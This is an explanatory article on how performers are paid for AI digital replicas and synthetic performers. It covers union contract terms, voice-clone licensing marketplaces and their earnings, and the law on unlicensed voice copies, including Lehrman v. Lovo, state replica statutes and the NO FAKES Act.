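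The studio owes nothing extra for a replica's work if the performer's existing pay would have covered it. SAG-AFTRA gives the example of an actor with a major role in a one-hour television show who works three days in person while her replica does the equivalent of another three. The Association of Talent Agents puts the guarantee for such a role at eight days, so all six fall within it. The studio also owes nothing extra for using a replica in a scene the performer acted in person, or for using replicas of actors employed under Schedule F, the part of the contract for highly paid performers.

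This system makes replicas a poor way to save on wages, but it depends on an estimate of how long the actor would have taken to perform the scene. The studio knows much more about its shooting schedule than the actor does.

If the studio uses the replica in a different film, it negotiates the price with the performer, and that price can't be lower than the minimum daily rate for an actor. The performer also generally receives the residuals she would have earned by doing the work herself.

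The film contract used to leave the price of an independently created replica to negotiation, though the studio had to contribute to the benefit plans. In 2026, the daily rate became the minimum, with residuals on top. That rate rises by 3% each July until 2029, so by the last year it will be about 12.6% higher than before the contract began.

The new minimum may still be low for a long performance. The Association of Talent Agents describes it as the minimum payment "for use" of the replica and doesn't mention multiplying it for work that would have taken several days. If an arbitrator also decided that no multiple applied, a studio could pay one day's wages for a voice that narrates an entire documentary series, provided the performer agreed. A performer with a well-known voice could negotiate a higher fee, but one whose clone competes with hundreds of others in a marketplace might not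 be able to.

Games companies pay for a vocal replica by the line. A line is about ten words, so a shopkeeper character with 600 words of generated dialogue has about 60 lines. Lines are easier to count than the days that filming would have taken, and the performer earns more if the company later adds dialogue.

### What a commercial costs with a human, a replica or a synthetic

The commercials contract gives enough detail to compare all three. Suppose an advertiser has one on-camera part to fill in a commercial that will run on streaming platforms for 13 weeks. The session fee is $1,000, a round number somewhat above the April 2026 rate, and the use fee is $3,000, the rate SAG-AFTRA lists. The example leaves out holding fees, which advertisers pay every 13 weeks to keep a performer from appearing in competitors' commercials.

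On top of the performer's pay, the advertiser contributes 23.5% of that pay to benefit plans and a few small industry funds, which is $235 on one session fee and $352.50 on one and a half. According to the breakdown SAG-AFTRA (2025) gave members, $335.25 of the $352.50 goes to the pension and health plans. Companies that authorise the advertisers' Joint Policy Committee to bargain for them contribute 19.95% until March 2028, which reduces the contributions to $199.50 and $299.25.

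The advertiser pays a human actor $1,000 for the session and can credit it against the $3,000 use fee, so it owes another $2,000 when the commercial runs. For a replica, it pays one and a half session fees, or $1,500. It can credit only one full session fee against the use fee, so it again owes another $2,000. The performer receives $3,500 in total, which is $500 more than for doing the job in person.

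| | Human actor | Digital replica | Synthetic performer, with a human also on camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session payment | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Contributions on the session payment | $235 | $352.50 | $352.50 |
| Use fee after any credit | $2,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Contributions on the use fee | $470 | $470 | None on this reading |
| **Total cost** | **$3,705** | **$4,322.50** | **$4,852.50** |
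| Who receives it | Actor $3,000; plans and funds $705 | Performer $3,500; plans and funds $822.50 | Benefit plans |

If the use fee is at least as large as the credit, the replica costs $617.50 more than the human however long the commercial runs. The difference hardly matters in a national network campaign, where use fees can reach $20,000 in 13 weeks. An advertiser might still choose the replica to avoid the cost of another shoot.

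Making the replica can increase the advertiser's costs. In an example from the full contract memorandum that SAG-AFTRA and the advertisers signed in May 2025, an actress films a yogurt commercial on one day and is scanned on another. She earns a session fee for each day, and the advertiser also owes the one and a half fees when her replica floats through a house in a later commercial. The advertiser owes no extra session payment if she negotiated a fee above scale that already covers the replica's work.

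The advertiser also cannot keep the replica indefinitely, though no such limit applies to an invented face. Unless the performer agrees otherwise, the advertiser must delete every copy when the right to use the last commercial made with the replica ends, and confirm this to her within 90 days.

The table's figure for the synthetic performer depends on how one reads an ambiguous sentence. The advertiser must pay 1.5 session fees "and contributions" based on those fees "and, where applicable", the use and holding fees that a human would have earned. The table assumes that the advertiser owes the use fees themselves. On a narrower reading, it owes only contributions calculated on them, so the $3,000 use fee would add just $705 and the synthetic performer would cost $2,557.50.

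The broader reading seems more likely, because the clause appears to treat synthetics roughly like replicas. The narrow reading would also make a synthetic much cheaper than a human performer, who costs $3,705, and that would defeat the purpose of the payment. But another provision supports the narrow reading. It requires an advertiser who uses a synthetic mainly to save money to pay the full equivalent of a human's session, holding and use fees. If every advertiser already owed about that much, this would be a penalty only if it came on top of the ordinary payment, and the contract does not say whether it does.

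Even on the broader reading, the payment only roughly matches the cost of an actor. For a year on streaming, with a use fee of $10,000, a human performer would cost $12,350 and a synthetic one $11,852.50. The formula also leaves out the travel, meals, wardrobe and hours on set that a synthetic performer makes unnecessary, so using one can save an advertiser money even when the fees are equal.

An advertiser that uses a synthetic pays the SAG-AFTRA Health Plan and the union's pension or retirement funds, and no individual performer receives any of the money. The advertiser must pay within 30 days of the first broadcast. The plans then tell the union which commercial used a synthetic, in what role, and how much the advertiser paid, so the union may not hear about a synthetic at all if the advertiser fails to pay. The arrangement gives little help to the actor who would have had the part. He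 loses the fee and the earnings that would have counted towards his own health coverage, although the plan has more money.

A commercial made entirely with synthetic performers has no set price. The advertiser and the union must negotiate in good faith over "the amount of the contribution, if any", so the advertiser might pay nothing. An advertiser who replaces only one actor in a cast of two, however, owes a set amount.

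Neither rule clearly covers commercials with synthetic faces and a human narrator. The set payment requires a human on camera, and the other rule applies only to commercials that use synthetics "exclusively". According to SAG-AFTRA's summary, any commercial without a human on camera is a matter for negotiation, which is probably what the two sides intended.

An advertiser may be able to pay less by using the prompting rule, under which it owes at least one session fee to an actor whose name or photograph goes into the prompt. Once the advertiser has met that rule, the contract's section on generative AI requires no further payment or discussion with the union. Read literally, the contract would let an advertiser pay one willing actor $1,000 to use his photograph and avoid the $4,852.50 it would owe for a face generated from a written description alone. The actor would at least receive the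 money himself, but for a single session fee he would be helping to create a synthetic performer that could take a part from someone else.

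## How do voice licensing markets work, and what do performers earn?

A performer can license a clone of her voice without taking a job on a production. She can put it in an open marketplace for any customer to use, approve each customer herself, or work with a voice company on terms her union has negotiated. Open marketplaces are the easiest to join and usually pay by usage. The main one pays roughly a thousandth of what a union session would for the same number of words. Some performers still earn a good income because many customers can use a clone at once, but the companies have not published figures showing how many performers do.

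### Open marketplaces

The largest case with published figures is the Voice Library of ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI speech. To join, a performer uploads about two hours of clear recordings. She then confirms her identity by reading a short prompt aloud within a time limit, according to ElevenLabs' *What are Voice Actor Payouts?* This check makes it harder to upload recordings of somebody else. The company then trains a clone of her voice, usually within a few hours, and reviews it before customers can find it.

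According to ElevenLabs, the performer sets the permitted uses, the price tier and the notice period, which is how long existing customers can keep using her voice after she withdraws it. She earns money each time a paying customer generates speech with the voice.

The contract gives her less control than this suggests. Under its *Voice Library Addendum*, updated in March 2026, ElevenLabs calculates her pay from factors it chooses, including the customer's subscription, the number of characters generated and her notice period. It pays nothing for use by customers on free plans. When a business uses her voice for an automated phone or chat agent, she earns at most one cent a minute. She also needs a paid subscription to collect the money.

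She also has limited control over what customers make her voice say. She can turn on a filter that checks their text for prohibited categories, but ElevenLabs does not guarantee that it will catch everything. If she turns it on later, it applies only to customers who add her voice after that. The addendum does not let her see or approve scripts.

The notice period can range from zero to two years, and a longer one may bring a higher rate. If a performer chooses two years and withdraws her voice in December 2026, new customers can no longer add it, but existing customers can generate new speech with it until December 2028 and keep using the resulting audio after that. Once she has shared the voice, she can lengthen the period but can't shorten it.

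Illinois residents can't take part, probably because the state's biometric privacy law lets individuals sue over the collection of voiceprints.

Some marketplaces offer performers less. The *Voice Library Addendum* from ACE Studio, which makes singing software, requires people who share a voice to let anyone use it commercially without payment or credit, and to accept a 180-day notice period.

### Famous voices and estates

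ElevenLabs has a separate marketplace for celebrity voices, which accepts only verified performers and owners of the relevant rights. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices* reports that this Iconic Marketplace opened in November 2025 with 28 voices, including those of the living actor Michael Caine and the late John Wayne and Judy Garland.

A company that wants to license a voice through ElevenLabs submits a request describing the format, audience and intended use. ElevenLabs passes the request to the performer or estate, who can refuse or negotiate. PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History’s Most Famous Voices* notes that the rights holder must approve each commercial use and sign terms before anyone generates audio. ElevenLabs has also partnered with CMG Worldwide, an agency that manages the estates of many dead celebrities, to bring in more voices.

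Caine can therefore turn down a particular advertisement, while a performer in the Voice Library can only restrict categories or withdraw and wait. The technology would allow individual approval in both cases, but approval takes time. A customer who wants Caine in particular will accept the delay, while one who wants a warm British narrator can choose another voice from the library.

### The union's agreements with voice companies

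SAG-AFTRA has tried to obtain individual approval for less famous performers by negotiating with voice companies directly. In early 2024, it announced an agreement with Replica Studios, an Australian company whose customers generated voices for games, films and training material. The agreement covered "digital voice replicas" of performers and was meant to secure their consent and fair pay. But the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) reported that many performers complained on social media that nobody had consulted them about the terms.

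Replica closed on 30 June 2025. MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down* reports that the company blamed strong competition and its failure to become profitable. Replica withdrew its voice library and looked for a buyer.

Narrativ, a marketplace for audio advertisements, signed an agreement with the union SAG-AFTRA in August 2024. The union's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains that a committee of members who work in commercials approved the terms. An advertiser must show the performer the product and draft script, and cannot use her voice clone until she accepts. She can set her own minimum price, at or above the union's, and ask for more on a particular job. Narrativ may not train a general voice model on her recordings, and must delete them and the clone if she leaves.

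Latka's *How Narrativ CEO Ben Gottdiener grew Narrativ to $660K revenue* puts Narrativ's 2025 revenue at $660,000 and its staff at six. If that is right, the business is small, and performers probably don't get much work there despite the excellent terms.

In October 2024, Ethovox, a company run by the voice actor Cissy Jones, agreed to pay performers for recordings to train its planned foundational model, a base system built from many voices in which no individual would be recognisable. Performers ordinarily have little claim to payment for such a blend. Under SAG-AFTRA's *Ethovox Foundational Voice Model Agreement* (2024), Ethovox pays at least $563 for the first hour of recording and $148 for each further half hour. The performers also share at least 3.6% of the model's gross revenue, divided according to how many hours of each person's audio it contains.

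For example, if the model earned $1 million in a quarter, the performers would share $36,000. Someone who supplied two of its 1,000 hours would receive $72. Ethovox would also contribute an additional 18.75% of both this money and the session fees to the health and retirement plans. The union can inspect the company's unredacted books to check the payments.

A performer cannot withdraw her recordings while Ethovox uses the model, perhaps because removing one speaker could mean retraining it. But if Ethovox sells the model, every performer's consent lapses until the buyer accepts the same obligations and the union approves the buyer's agreement.

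*In the studio with voice actor Cissy Jones* (Miller, 2025) still described Jones as Ethovox's chief executive that March. The agreement was due to expire on 31 October 2025 unless both sides extended it, and neither appears to have announced an extension. If it has expired, the performers would have to argue that the revenue share is one of the obligations meant to continue after expiry.

### Audiobook narrators

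In September 2024 Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, invited a small group of American narrators on ACX, its service for matching authors with narrators, to make replicas of their own voices. A narrator records scripts for about two and a half hours and then chooses which books to audition for with the replica. If an author accepts, the narrator corrects the pronunciation and pacing of the recording.

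At first, narrators could earn only a share of royalties. ACX's *Now in Beta* (2025) announced that they could also charge a fee per finished hour, or combine a smaller fee with royalties. Under a royalty share, the narrator receives 10% or 12.5% of the audiobook's income, depending on which royalty system applies, and the author receives three times as much. The initial term is seven years.

According to ACX's *Voice Replica Beta Help for Producers*, replica projects don't have the early 15-minute checkpoint used for live narration, and an author can cancel up to seven days after receiving the audiobook. A narrator can therefore do the editing and still lose the job. Audible promises not to use a replica commercially without the narrator's consent, but it may use the recordings to develop its replica technology.

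### What creators have earned

By November 2025, people who shared their voices on ElevenLabs had earned $11 million. About six months later, the figure had passed $22 million, and the company counted more than 10,400 earners. That is a mean of about $2,100 each since payments began. For those six months alone, the mean is about $1,060, or $176 a month.

These averages do not show what a typical creator earns. The mean would be about $2,100 if every creator earned the same amount. It would also be about $2,100 if the top tenth earned 90% of the $22 million, averaging about $19,000 each, and the rest averaged about $235. ElevenLabs has not published the median, which would show what a creator in the middle of the range earned. Voices that appear first in searches or in the company's selected collections probably get much more use than the rest. The figure of 10,400 counts only people who are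 earning, so it leaves out those who uploaded a voice that nobody used.

ElevenLabs publishes success stories alongside its totals. The actor Jessica Anne Bogart has earned more from the marketplace than from her previous five years of acting combined. Simon Patrick earns a full-time living from a British male voice called Christopher, and his daughter was able to leave her job and write because of the income from her own voice. These cases show that substantial earnings are possible, but the company chose them and they include no dollar amounts. Patrick was also among its first few hundred users, so he started with far fewer competitors than someone joining now. Bogart's comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how much acting work she had.

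*A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice* (Royle, 2026) describes an independent case. Victoria Lynn Carroll, a voice actor with ten years of full-time experience, spent about a day making each of two voice clones and earns more than $4,500 a month from them. This is about 25 times ElevenLabs' recent monthly mean, although Royle does not name the companies that license Carroll's voice. Carroll had been getting less work, which she attributes to AI, and she says the clones have made up for the loss. Royle warns that ordinary people who try this should expect to earn much less.

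*ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs* (Dina, 2026) reported in July 2026 that ElevenLabs had revenue of $600 million. If that is an annual figure and payments to creators continue at $11 million every six months, creators receive a little under 4% of it. This is close to the percentage in the Ethovox agreement, but the two are not equivalent because ElevenLabs sells many services that use no marketplace voice. Creators' share of the revenue from their own voices must therefore be higher.

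### The same words at union rates

Morrison's *How to monetize your voice with ElevenLabs Voice Library* gives a default rate of about $0.03 per 1,000 characters. The guide is undated, and the current contract does not guarantee a fixed rate, so the following figures are approximate.

A 3,000-word script takes about 20 minutes to read aloud, so a performer could ordinarily record it in a one-hour session. At the union minimum in the Ethovox agreement, she would receive $563, plus $105.56 for her benefit plans. If an English word averages six characters including the space, the script has 18,000 characters, and a performer whose voice on the ElevenLabs marketplace is used to read it would earn 54 cents. ElevenLabs pays nothing into a health or pension plan, because the performer is not an employee.

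She would earn $12.60 each time her voice clone read a 70,000-word novel, so earning $563 would take roughly 45 novels, or about 3.1 million words. ElevenLabs estimates that an author can produce a full audiobook with a marketplace voice for less than $100 in credits, so the performer would receive at least about an eighth of what the author pays.

Other marketplaces may pay more per minute. Kits AI, which provides voices for music, pays $0.20 per downloaded minute, compared with about $0.03 for a minute of speech at Morrison's rate. But Kits AI pays only for downloads, and customers may generate several versions and download only the best one.

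The marketplace compares better when pay is measured by hours worked. Two hours of recording under the Ethovox agreement would pay $859, less than half the $2,100 mean on ElevenLabs. But the union performer knows her pay before she starts, while a marketplace performer may earn almost nothing for providing a voice that can read unlimited text.

### What to look for in a licence

The National Association of Voice Actors' *fAIr Voices* sorts companies' policies by consent, control, compensation, security, sourcing and training. These are useful headings, but a performer also needs to know how long the licence lasts, who else can use it and what happens if the company changes hands.

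| Term | What a careful performer would want | How some existing contracts compare |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Approval of each script, or a narrow list of uses | Narrativ requires approval; ElevenLabs offers an imperfect filter |
| Exclusivity | Freedom to license the voice elsewhere, or extra pay for giving that up | ElevenLabs' addendum has no exclusivity clause |
| Duration | A fixed end date and a new price on renewal | Ethovox can use recordings for as long as it uses the model |
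| Training | Separate consent and payment for training other models | Narrativ may not train a general model; ACX may use recordings to develop its technology |
| Sublicensing | No transfer of the voice to others without approval | ACE Studio lets anyone use a shared voice free |
| Audit | Regular usage reports and a right to check the accounts | Ethovox must open its books to the union; ElevenLabs' addendum has no audit clause |
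| Revocation | Short notice, then deletion of the clone and recordings | Narrativ deletes both; ElevenLabs' notice period can last two years |
| Failure or sale | Deletion on closure, and no transfer without new consent | SAG-AFTRA can reject a buyer's agreement with Ethovox |

An audit clause matters most when pay depends on usage, because only the company knows how often customers used the voice. A performer who receives $40 one week and $4 the next can't tell whether demand fell or the company changed its formula. ElevenLabs can also suspend a performer's payments at its "sole discretion", so she might not be paid even if the count is accurate.

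Replica's closure shows why a performer should ask, before she signs, what will happen to her recordings if the company fails. A company that has run out of money may have nobody left to delete recordings properly, and its voices may be among the few assets a buyer wants. The Ethovox clause handles this better than a promise to delete, because a buyer has no consent to use the recordings until it accepts the performers' terms, though bankruptcy law might still interfere with the clause. A performer on ElevenLabs who objected to a new owner could withdraw, but her voice would remain in use for two more years if she had chosen that notice period.

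### Is the market good for performers?

The market can provide income to people who would otherwise have little access to voice work. Brad Barlow, a radio host in Idaho, had wanted to do character voices for years but found the profession hard to enter. He now has 20 voices on ElevenLabs. A performer can also earn while she sleeps or works elsewhere. Bogart has had live recording jobs from customers who first found her clone.

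Cheap voices also let people make recordings they could not otherwise afford. Patrick turned to ElevenLabs because a conventional audiobook of his daughter's novel would have cost more than $3,000. He says authors come to him on behalf of readers with dyslexia or poor sight. In September 2024, 96% of self-published books on Amazon's Kindle service had no audiobook, according to The Star's *Audible to start generating AI voice replicas of select audiobook narrators* (2024). Many of these books would never have earned enough to pay a narrator, so using a replica to read them may not take anyone's job. But Amazon had introduced computer-generated narration a year earlier, which suggests price was not the only obstacle.

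The strongest objection is to the terms, under which ElevenLabs sets the rate and can remove a voice without notice, while the performer may have to wait two years to leave. She also agrees that the company and its customers owe her no royalties beyond what the addendum provides. A company with thousands of interchangeable voices has little reason to negotiate with any one performer. She can partly protect herself by choosing the option to withdraw immediately, though this may lower her rate.

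Licensing can also undercut the performer's own live work, because a customer who would have paid her $563 for a session can use her clone and pay her 54 cents. Carroll decided that AI voices would take work from her whether or not she took part. That is a reasonable argument for someone whose bookings are already falling, but an actor with regular clients has more to lose. Union rules also forbid members to license a replica for non-union commercials. ElevenLabs gives every customer a commercial licence, so a member who shares her voice openly cannot reliably keep it out of those commercials.

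The library may also push down rates for performers who never join it. Customers can upload an audio file and search for similar voices, so an advertiser who likes an actor's audition but finds her rate too high can look for a cheaper match.

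## What can a performer do about an unlicensed copy?

In the United States, if someone copies a performer's voice or face without permission, the performer usually has to sue under state law. Copyright helps only if the copier used an actual recording and the performer owns the rights in it. The right of publicity can cover the voice itself, but it varies by state, and some versions apply only to well-known people or to commercial uses. Congress has been considering a national right since 2023 but had not passed one by early December 2026. Performers can also ask platforms to remove a copy under the platforms' own policies.

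### Copyright and the sound of a voice

Copyright in a sound recording covers the particular sounds captured in it, so the owner can stop other people from duplicating, remixing or selling those sounds. Under section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act, these rights don't extend to new recordings of other sounds, even close imitations. A tribute singer who has a licence for the song can therefore copy a star's delivery without infringing the copyright in the star's recording. A voice clone reading a new script is in much the same position, because nobody has recorded those sounds before.

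A developer may still infringe copyright by copying recordings to train the model. But the claim belongs to whoever owns the recordings, usually the studio for a film or the label for a record.

American courts began filling this gap long before AI. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial, but her agent refused. Young & Rubicam had permission to use the song, so it hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. Many people who heard the commercial thought it was Midler.

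In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit allowed Bette Midler to sue over a commercial that imitated her voice. She had no copyright claim, and California's publicity statute did not help because the voice in the commercial was another singer's. But the court held that under California's common law, which judges develop case by case, an advertiser commits a wrong if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

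Each part of that rule limits who can use it. An audiobook narrator may have a distinctive voice, but few listeners could name the narrator. A clone used in a film does not obviously sell a product. A developer may say any resemblance was accidental. The court also declined to hold that every imitation of a voice in advertising is unlawful.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

In May 2024, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, New York voice actors without Midler's fame, sued Lovo, a company that sold AI voiceovers by subscription. In July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken decided in *Opinion and Order* which of their claims could go ahead. A judge at that stage assumes the plaintiffs' account is true, so the facts below are allegations, not trial findings.

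In October 2019 a user called "tomlsg" on the freelance marketplace Fiverr asked Sage to record some scripts. The plaintiffs say he was Tom Lee, a co-founder of Lovo. When Sage asked what the recordings were for, he replied that they were test scripts for radio advertisements and that only people inside the company would hear them. She delivered the recordings and received $400.

In May 2020, another anonymous user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, asked Lehrman for recordings for "research purposes only". Before sending the files, Lehrman asked for and received a written guarantee that the company would not use them for anything else or rearrange the words. He was paid $1,200.

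In July 2023 the two actors heard a podcast, *Deadline Strike Talk*, in which an artificial voice sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo had been selling a clone of his voice as "Kyle Snow", the software's default voice, and one of Sage's as "Sally Coleman". It had also played Sage's real recording next to her clone in a pitch to investors, then put the pitch on YouTube. When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo acknowledged making both "fictitious characters" from the Fiverr recordings, but said its use was "fully permissioned". It also said that the voices sold poorly and that it had removed them, which the actors dispute.

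#### The claims that survived

The contract claims went ahead largely because Lehrman and Sage had asked questions in writing. New York requires a signed document for agreements that cannot be performed within a year, and Lovo argued that chat messages from anonymous accounts did not qualify. Oetken held that a username can serve as a signature. Fiverr's standard terms did not defeat the claims either. They can be read as giving voiceover buyers only basic rights, with commercial and broadcast rights sold separately, and Lovo had not bought those.

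The claims that matter most for other performers were brought under sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law, the state's version of the right of publicity. A company needs a living person's written consent to use her name, picture or voice in New York for advertising or trade. Oetken rejected Lovo's argument that the legislature, by adding digital replicas of dead performers to the law in 2021, must have meant to leave out replicas of the living. New York's highest court had held in 2018, in a case the actress Lindsay Lohan brought over a video game character, that a computer-generated image can count as a person's portrait, so the legislature had no need to mention living people again. Oetken also saw no reason to treat voices more narrowly than pictures.

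He also held that giving the clones invented names did not protect Lovo. The plaintiffs had to show only that people could recognise the voices. They had statements from colleagues who had recognised them, and Lovo had advertised its clones as "practically indistinguishable" from the originals.

New York's one-year deadline for suing was a more serious difficulty. The year normally runs from first publication, and Lovo had published some of the material in 2020. But republication can restart the period. Oetken thought this exception might well apply to a clone, because it keeps producing new audio, whereas an old photograph in an advertisement stays the same. He left the question open until the parties had gathered more evidence.

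The consumer protection claims also survived. Lovo promised subscribers full commercial rights, but if it never had the actors' consent, a subscriber who used Kyle Snow in an advertisement could be liable to Lehrman too. Customers had therefore bought something worth less than Lovo promised, and the actors could sue as competitors who lost work because of the false promise.

One copyright claim went ahead in full. Lovo had used part of Sage's actual recording in its promotional material, which is ordinary copying.

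#### The claims that failed

The judge dismissed the copyright claims over the clones' output under section 114(b) because, in his view, the plaintiffs were asking for copyright in their voices themselves. He also dismissed the claim that Lovo infringed copyright by training on their recordings, but only because they hadn't explained in the complaint what training involves, and he invited them to try again.

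Federal trademark law, which also covers some false endorsements, did not help the plaintiffs. A trademark identifies the source of a product. Clients pay a voice actor for the sound of her voice, so Judge Oetken treated the voice as the product itself. He compared the case to an earlier one in which Babe Ruth's daughters failed to stop a publisher from putting photographs of Ruth in a baseball calendar. Ruth was recognisable, but the photographs showed what was in the calendar, not who had made it. Oetken also worried that the plaintiffs' theory might let Lehrman sue a new actor for working with a naturally similar voice, because trademark law does not require intent to copy.

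The fraud claim failed even though the actors said Lovo had lied about its plans. If a contract includes a promise that one side never meant to keep, New York courts treat that as a breach of contract rather than fraud. They also limit fraud damages to the victim's out-of-pocket losses, and Lovo had paid the agreed fees. The remaining claims, for unjust enrichment, conversion (taking someone's property) and unfair competition, failed mainly because the Civil Rights Law displaces them.

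#### The bankruptcy

Lehrman and Sage filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Lovo asked Judge Oetken to dismiss the rewritten training claim, and he scheduled a hearing for 16 June 2026, but it never took place. Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy on 27 May, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). Oetken halted the lawsuit the next day "pending further order", as ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026). In a Chapter 7 case, a trustee sells what a company owns and divides the money among its creditors.

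The actors can ask the bankruptcy court for a share of Lovo's money, but there is little to share. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) gives the company's own estimate of $245,224 in assets and $17,788 in liabilities. The liabilities evidently include little or nothing for the lawsuit. If the trustee paid them and had no expenses, about $227,000 would remain. Lehrman and Sage sued on behalf of other voice actors as well, and Lovo had advertised that it built its software from "1000s of voices". If 1,000 speakers had equal claims, each would receive about $227, less than Sage's original fee.

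The two actors could also sue Lovo's customers, but they would have to find them, and the one-year limit may already protect many.

The ruling is less useful to the people who won it than to other performers, who can cite its reasoning to argue that New York's law covers voice clones of people who are not famous. However, other judges do not have to follow a trial court's decision, and this one does not resolve any questions about training.

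Lawsuits against several larger companies may let courts go further. David Greene, a former host on the American public radio network NPR, is suing Google in California over a voice in NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into podcast-style conversations. In October 2026 a judge rejected Google's argument that his complaint was legally insufficient (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). Google has said it based the voice on a paid actor. If so, the case resembles Midler's, and the outcome may depend largely on whether Google meant to imitate Greene.

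Book narrators and others are suing Google and Meta over the use of their voices to develop AI, and both companies asked judges in the summer of 2026 to dismiss the cases (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026). The songwriter Jason Isbell and other musicians have filed a proposed class action against the music generator Suno. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* says their complaint concerns the use of musicians' identifying attributes, which is closer to a publicity claim than a copyright claim.

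### State laws written for replicas

California has two statutes on replicas, both in force since 1 January 2025. The first makes a replica clause in a performer's contract unenforceable if the clause lets a producer use the replica for work she would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and neither a lawyer nor a union negotiated replica terms for her. New York has a similar law.

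Suppose an actress with no lawyer or union signs a contract that allows the producer to use her replica "for any purpose, in all media". In California, the producer could not rely on those words as consent to replace her in a second film. The rest of her contract would stand. If the producer replaced her anyway, she would need a publicity or contract claim to seek damages, because the statute does not award them.

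The second Californian statute protects performers for 70 years after their death. Anyone who uses a replica of a dead performer in a film, series or sound recording without the rights holders' permission owes $10,000 or the actual loss, whichever is greater. The statute makes exceptions for news, satire, documentaries and similar uses. California already protected the dead against unauthorised advertising and merchandise, but it largely exempted films and other creative works, where a replica is most likely to replace a performance.

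New York's postmortem right of publicity lasts 40 years and covers people who lived in the state when they died. Under the 2021 version of the law, a producer could avoid liability for a replica in a scripted work by adding a conspicuous disclaimer. An amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 requires consent from the heirs or executors.

Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, a voice includes a simulation, so a plaintiff need not show that anyone used her actual voice, as Midler had to under California's statute. The act also allows suits against people who distribute software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. Record labels can sue on behalf of artists signed exclusively to them. The right lasts ten years after death, and then for as long as somebody keeps using it commercially.

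These differences can decide a case. A little-known narrator has a good argument in New York if a company sells a clone of her voice, but she must sue quickly. In California, she may struggle to meet the *Midler* standard if the company merely hired or generated a sound-alike. Whether an estate has any claim may depend on the state where the performer had her permanent home when she died.

### Denmark and the United Kingdom

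In 2025 the Danish government proposed giving everyone a right against realistic digital imitations of their face, voice or body, and giving performers a separate right against imitations of their performances. Both rights would last for 50 years after death, and neither would require the person to be famous. Satire and parody would be exempt. The government placed the rights in copyright law, although they protect people rather than works. The draft set a start date of 31 March 2026, so a performer should check what parliament enacted before relying on these rights.

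British law has no right of publicity. A performer there has rights over recordings of her own performances, but not over imitations. Her closest substitute is a claim for passing off, which requires her to show that the public was misled in a way that damages her trade. Rihanna won on this basis in 2015, when the Court of Appeal agreed that shoppers might think she had approved a Topshop T-shirt with her picture on it. An unknown narrator could rarely prove that the public was misled in a similar way.

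In 1959, the actor Alastair Sim tried to stop Heinz from using another actor, Ron Moody, to imitate his voice in television commercials, but the court refused him an immediate injunction. Data protection law offers another route, because a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, but it was not designed to set a price on a performance. In December 2024, the UK government opened a consultation on several questions, including whether the country needs a personality right.

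### What the NO FAKES Act would do

In the United States, a federal bill called the NO FAKES Act would give every individual control over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), the version introduced on 20 May 2026 was the fourth in about three years. The details below come from the sponsors' rewritten text, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which includes the changes the Senate Judiciary Committee reportedly adopted in June.

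The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated, highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. Under the bill, a performer could license the right to her replica but could not sell it during her lifetime, and no creditor or bankruptcy court could take it from her. This would matter if a company like Lovo failed and a buyer wanted its voices.

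A licence from a living adult could last no more than ten years. It would have to be in writing, carry her signature and include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses, a phrase the union contracts also use. For a minor, the limit would be five years or her eighteenth birthday, whichever came first, and a court would have to approve the licence. None of these limits would apply if a union contract that addresses replicas governed the licence. Works made under a licence could stay in circulation after it expired, so a studio would not have to withdraw an old film.

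The right would last ten years after death. The heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years in total, by showing recent authorised use. Keeping a film or record on sale would count, so the estate of almost any well-known actor could renew. Estates of people who died at least ten years before the bill became law would have to register within 90 days of it taking effect. John Wayne died in 1979, so his estate would have to meet that deadline, and its right would end in 2049.

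#### Who would be liable

| Who | What makes them liable | Minimum damages |
|---|---|---|
| A person who posts a replica | Knowing it is unauthorised, or wilfully avoiding that knowledge | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service, such as an advertiser | The same | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that tries in good faith to follow the rules | Leaving a replica up after a valid notice or court order | $25,000 per work |
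| A platform that does not try | The same | $5,000 per copy or display, up to $750,000 per work |
| A company that makes a cloning tool | Knowingly offering a tool built or marketed for unauthorised replicas of specific people | Usually $25,000 per product |

A performer could claim her actual losses plus the copier's profits if the total came to more. She would have three years to claim from when she discovered the copy or should have discovered it, which is much better for her than New York's one year from publication. Labelling the copy as AI would not be a defence. An advertiser that honestly believed it had a licence would owe nothing if it withdrew the commercial as soon as practicable after learning it had none.

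A company that offers a general voice generator would not be liable merely because a customer used it to clone somebody. The performer would have to show that the product was primarily designed to copy specifically identified people without permission, had little other commercial use, or was promoted for that purpose. Lovo could have argued that a service with thousands of voices under invented names met none of these conditions. It would have had more trouble defending the tutorials it published in Lehrman's cloned voice, because those would be replicas that Lovo itself had released.

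Under the bill, the maker of a purely coincidental likeness would not be liable if the real person had no public recognition or her likeness had no commercial value. A famous performer could still object to a coincidental likeness once its maker knew about the resemblance.

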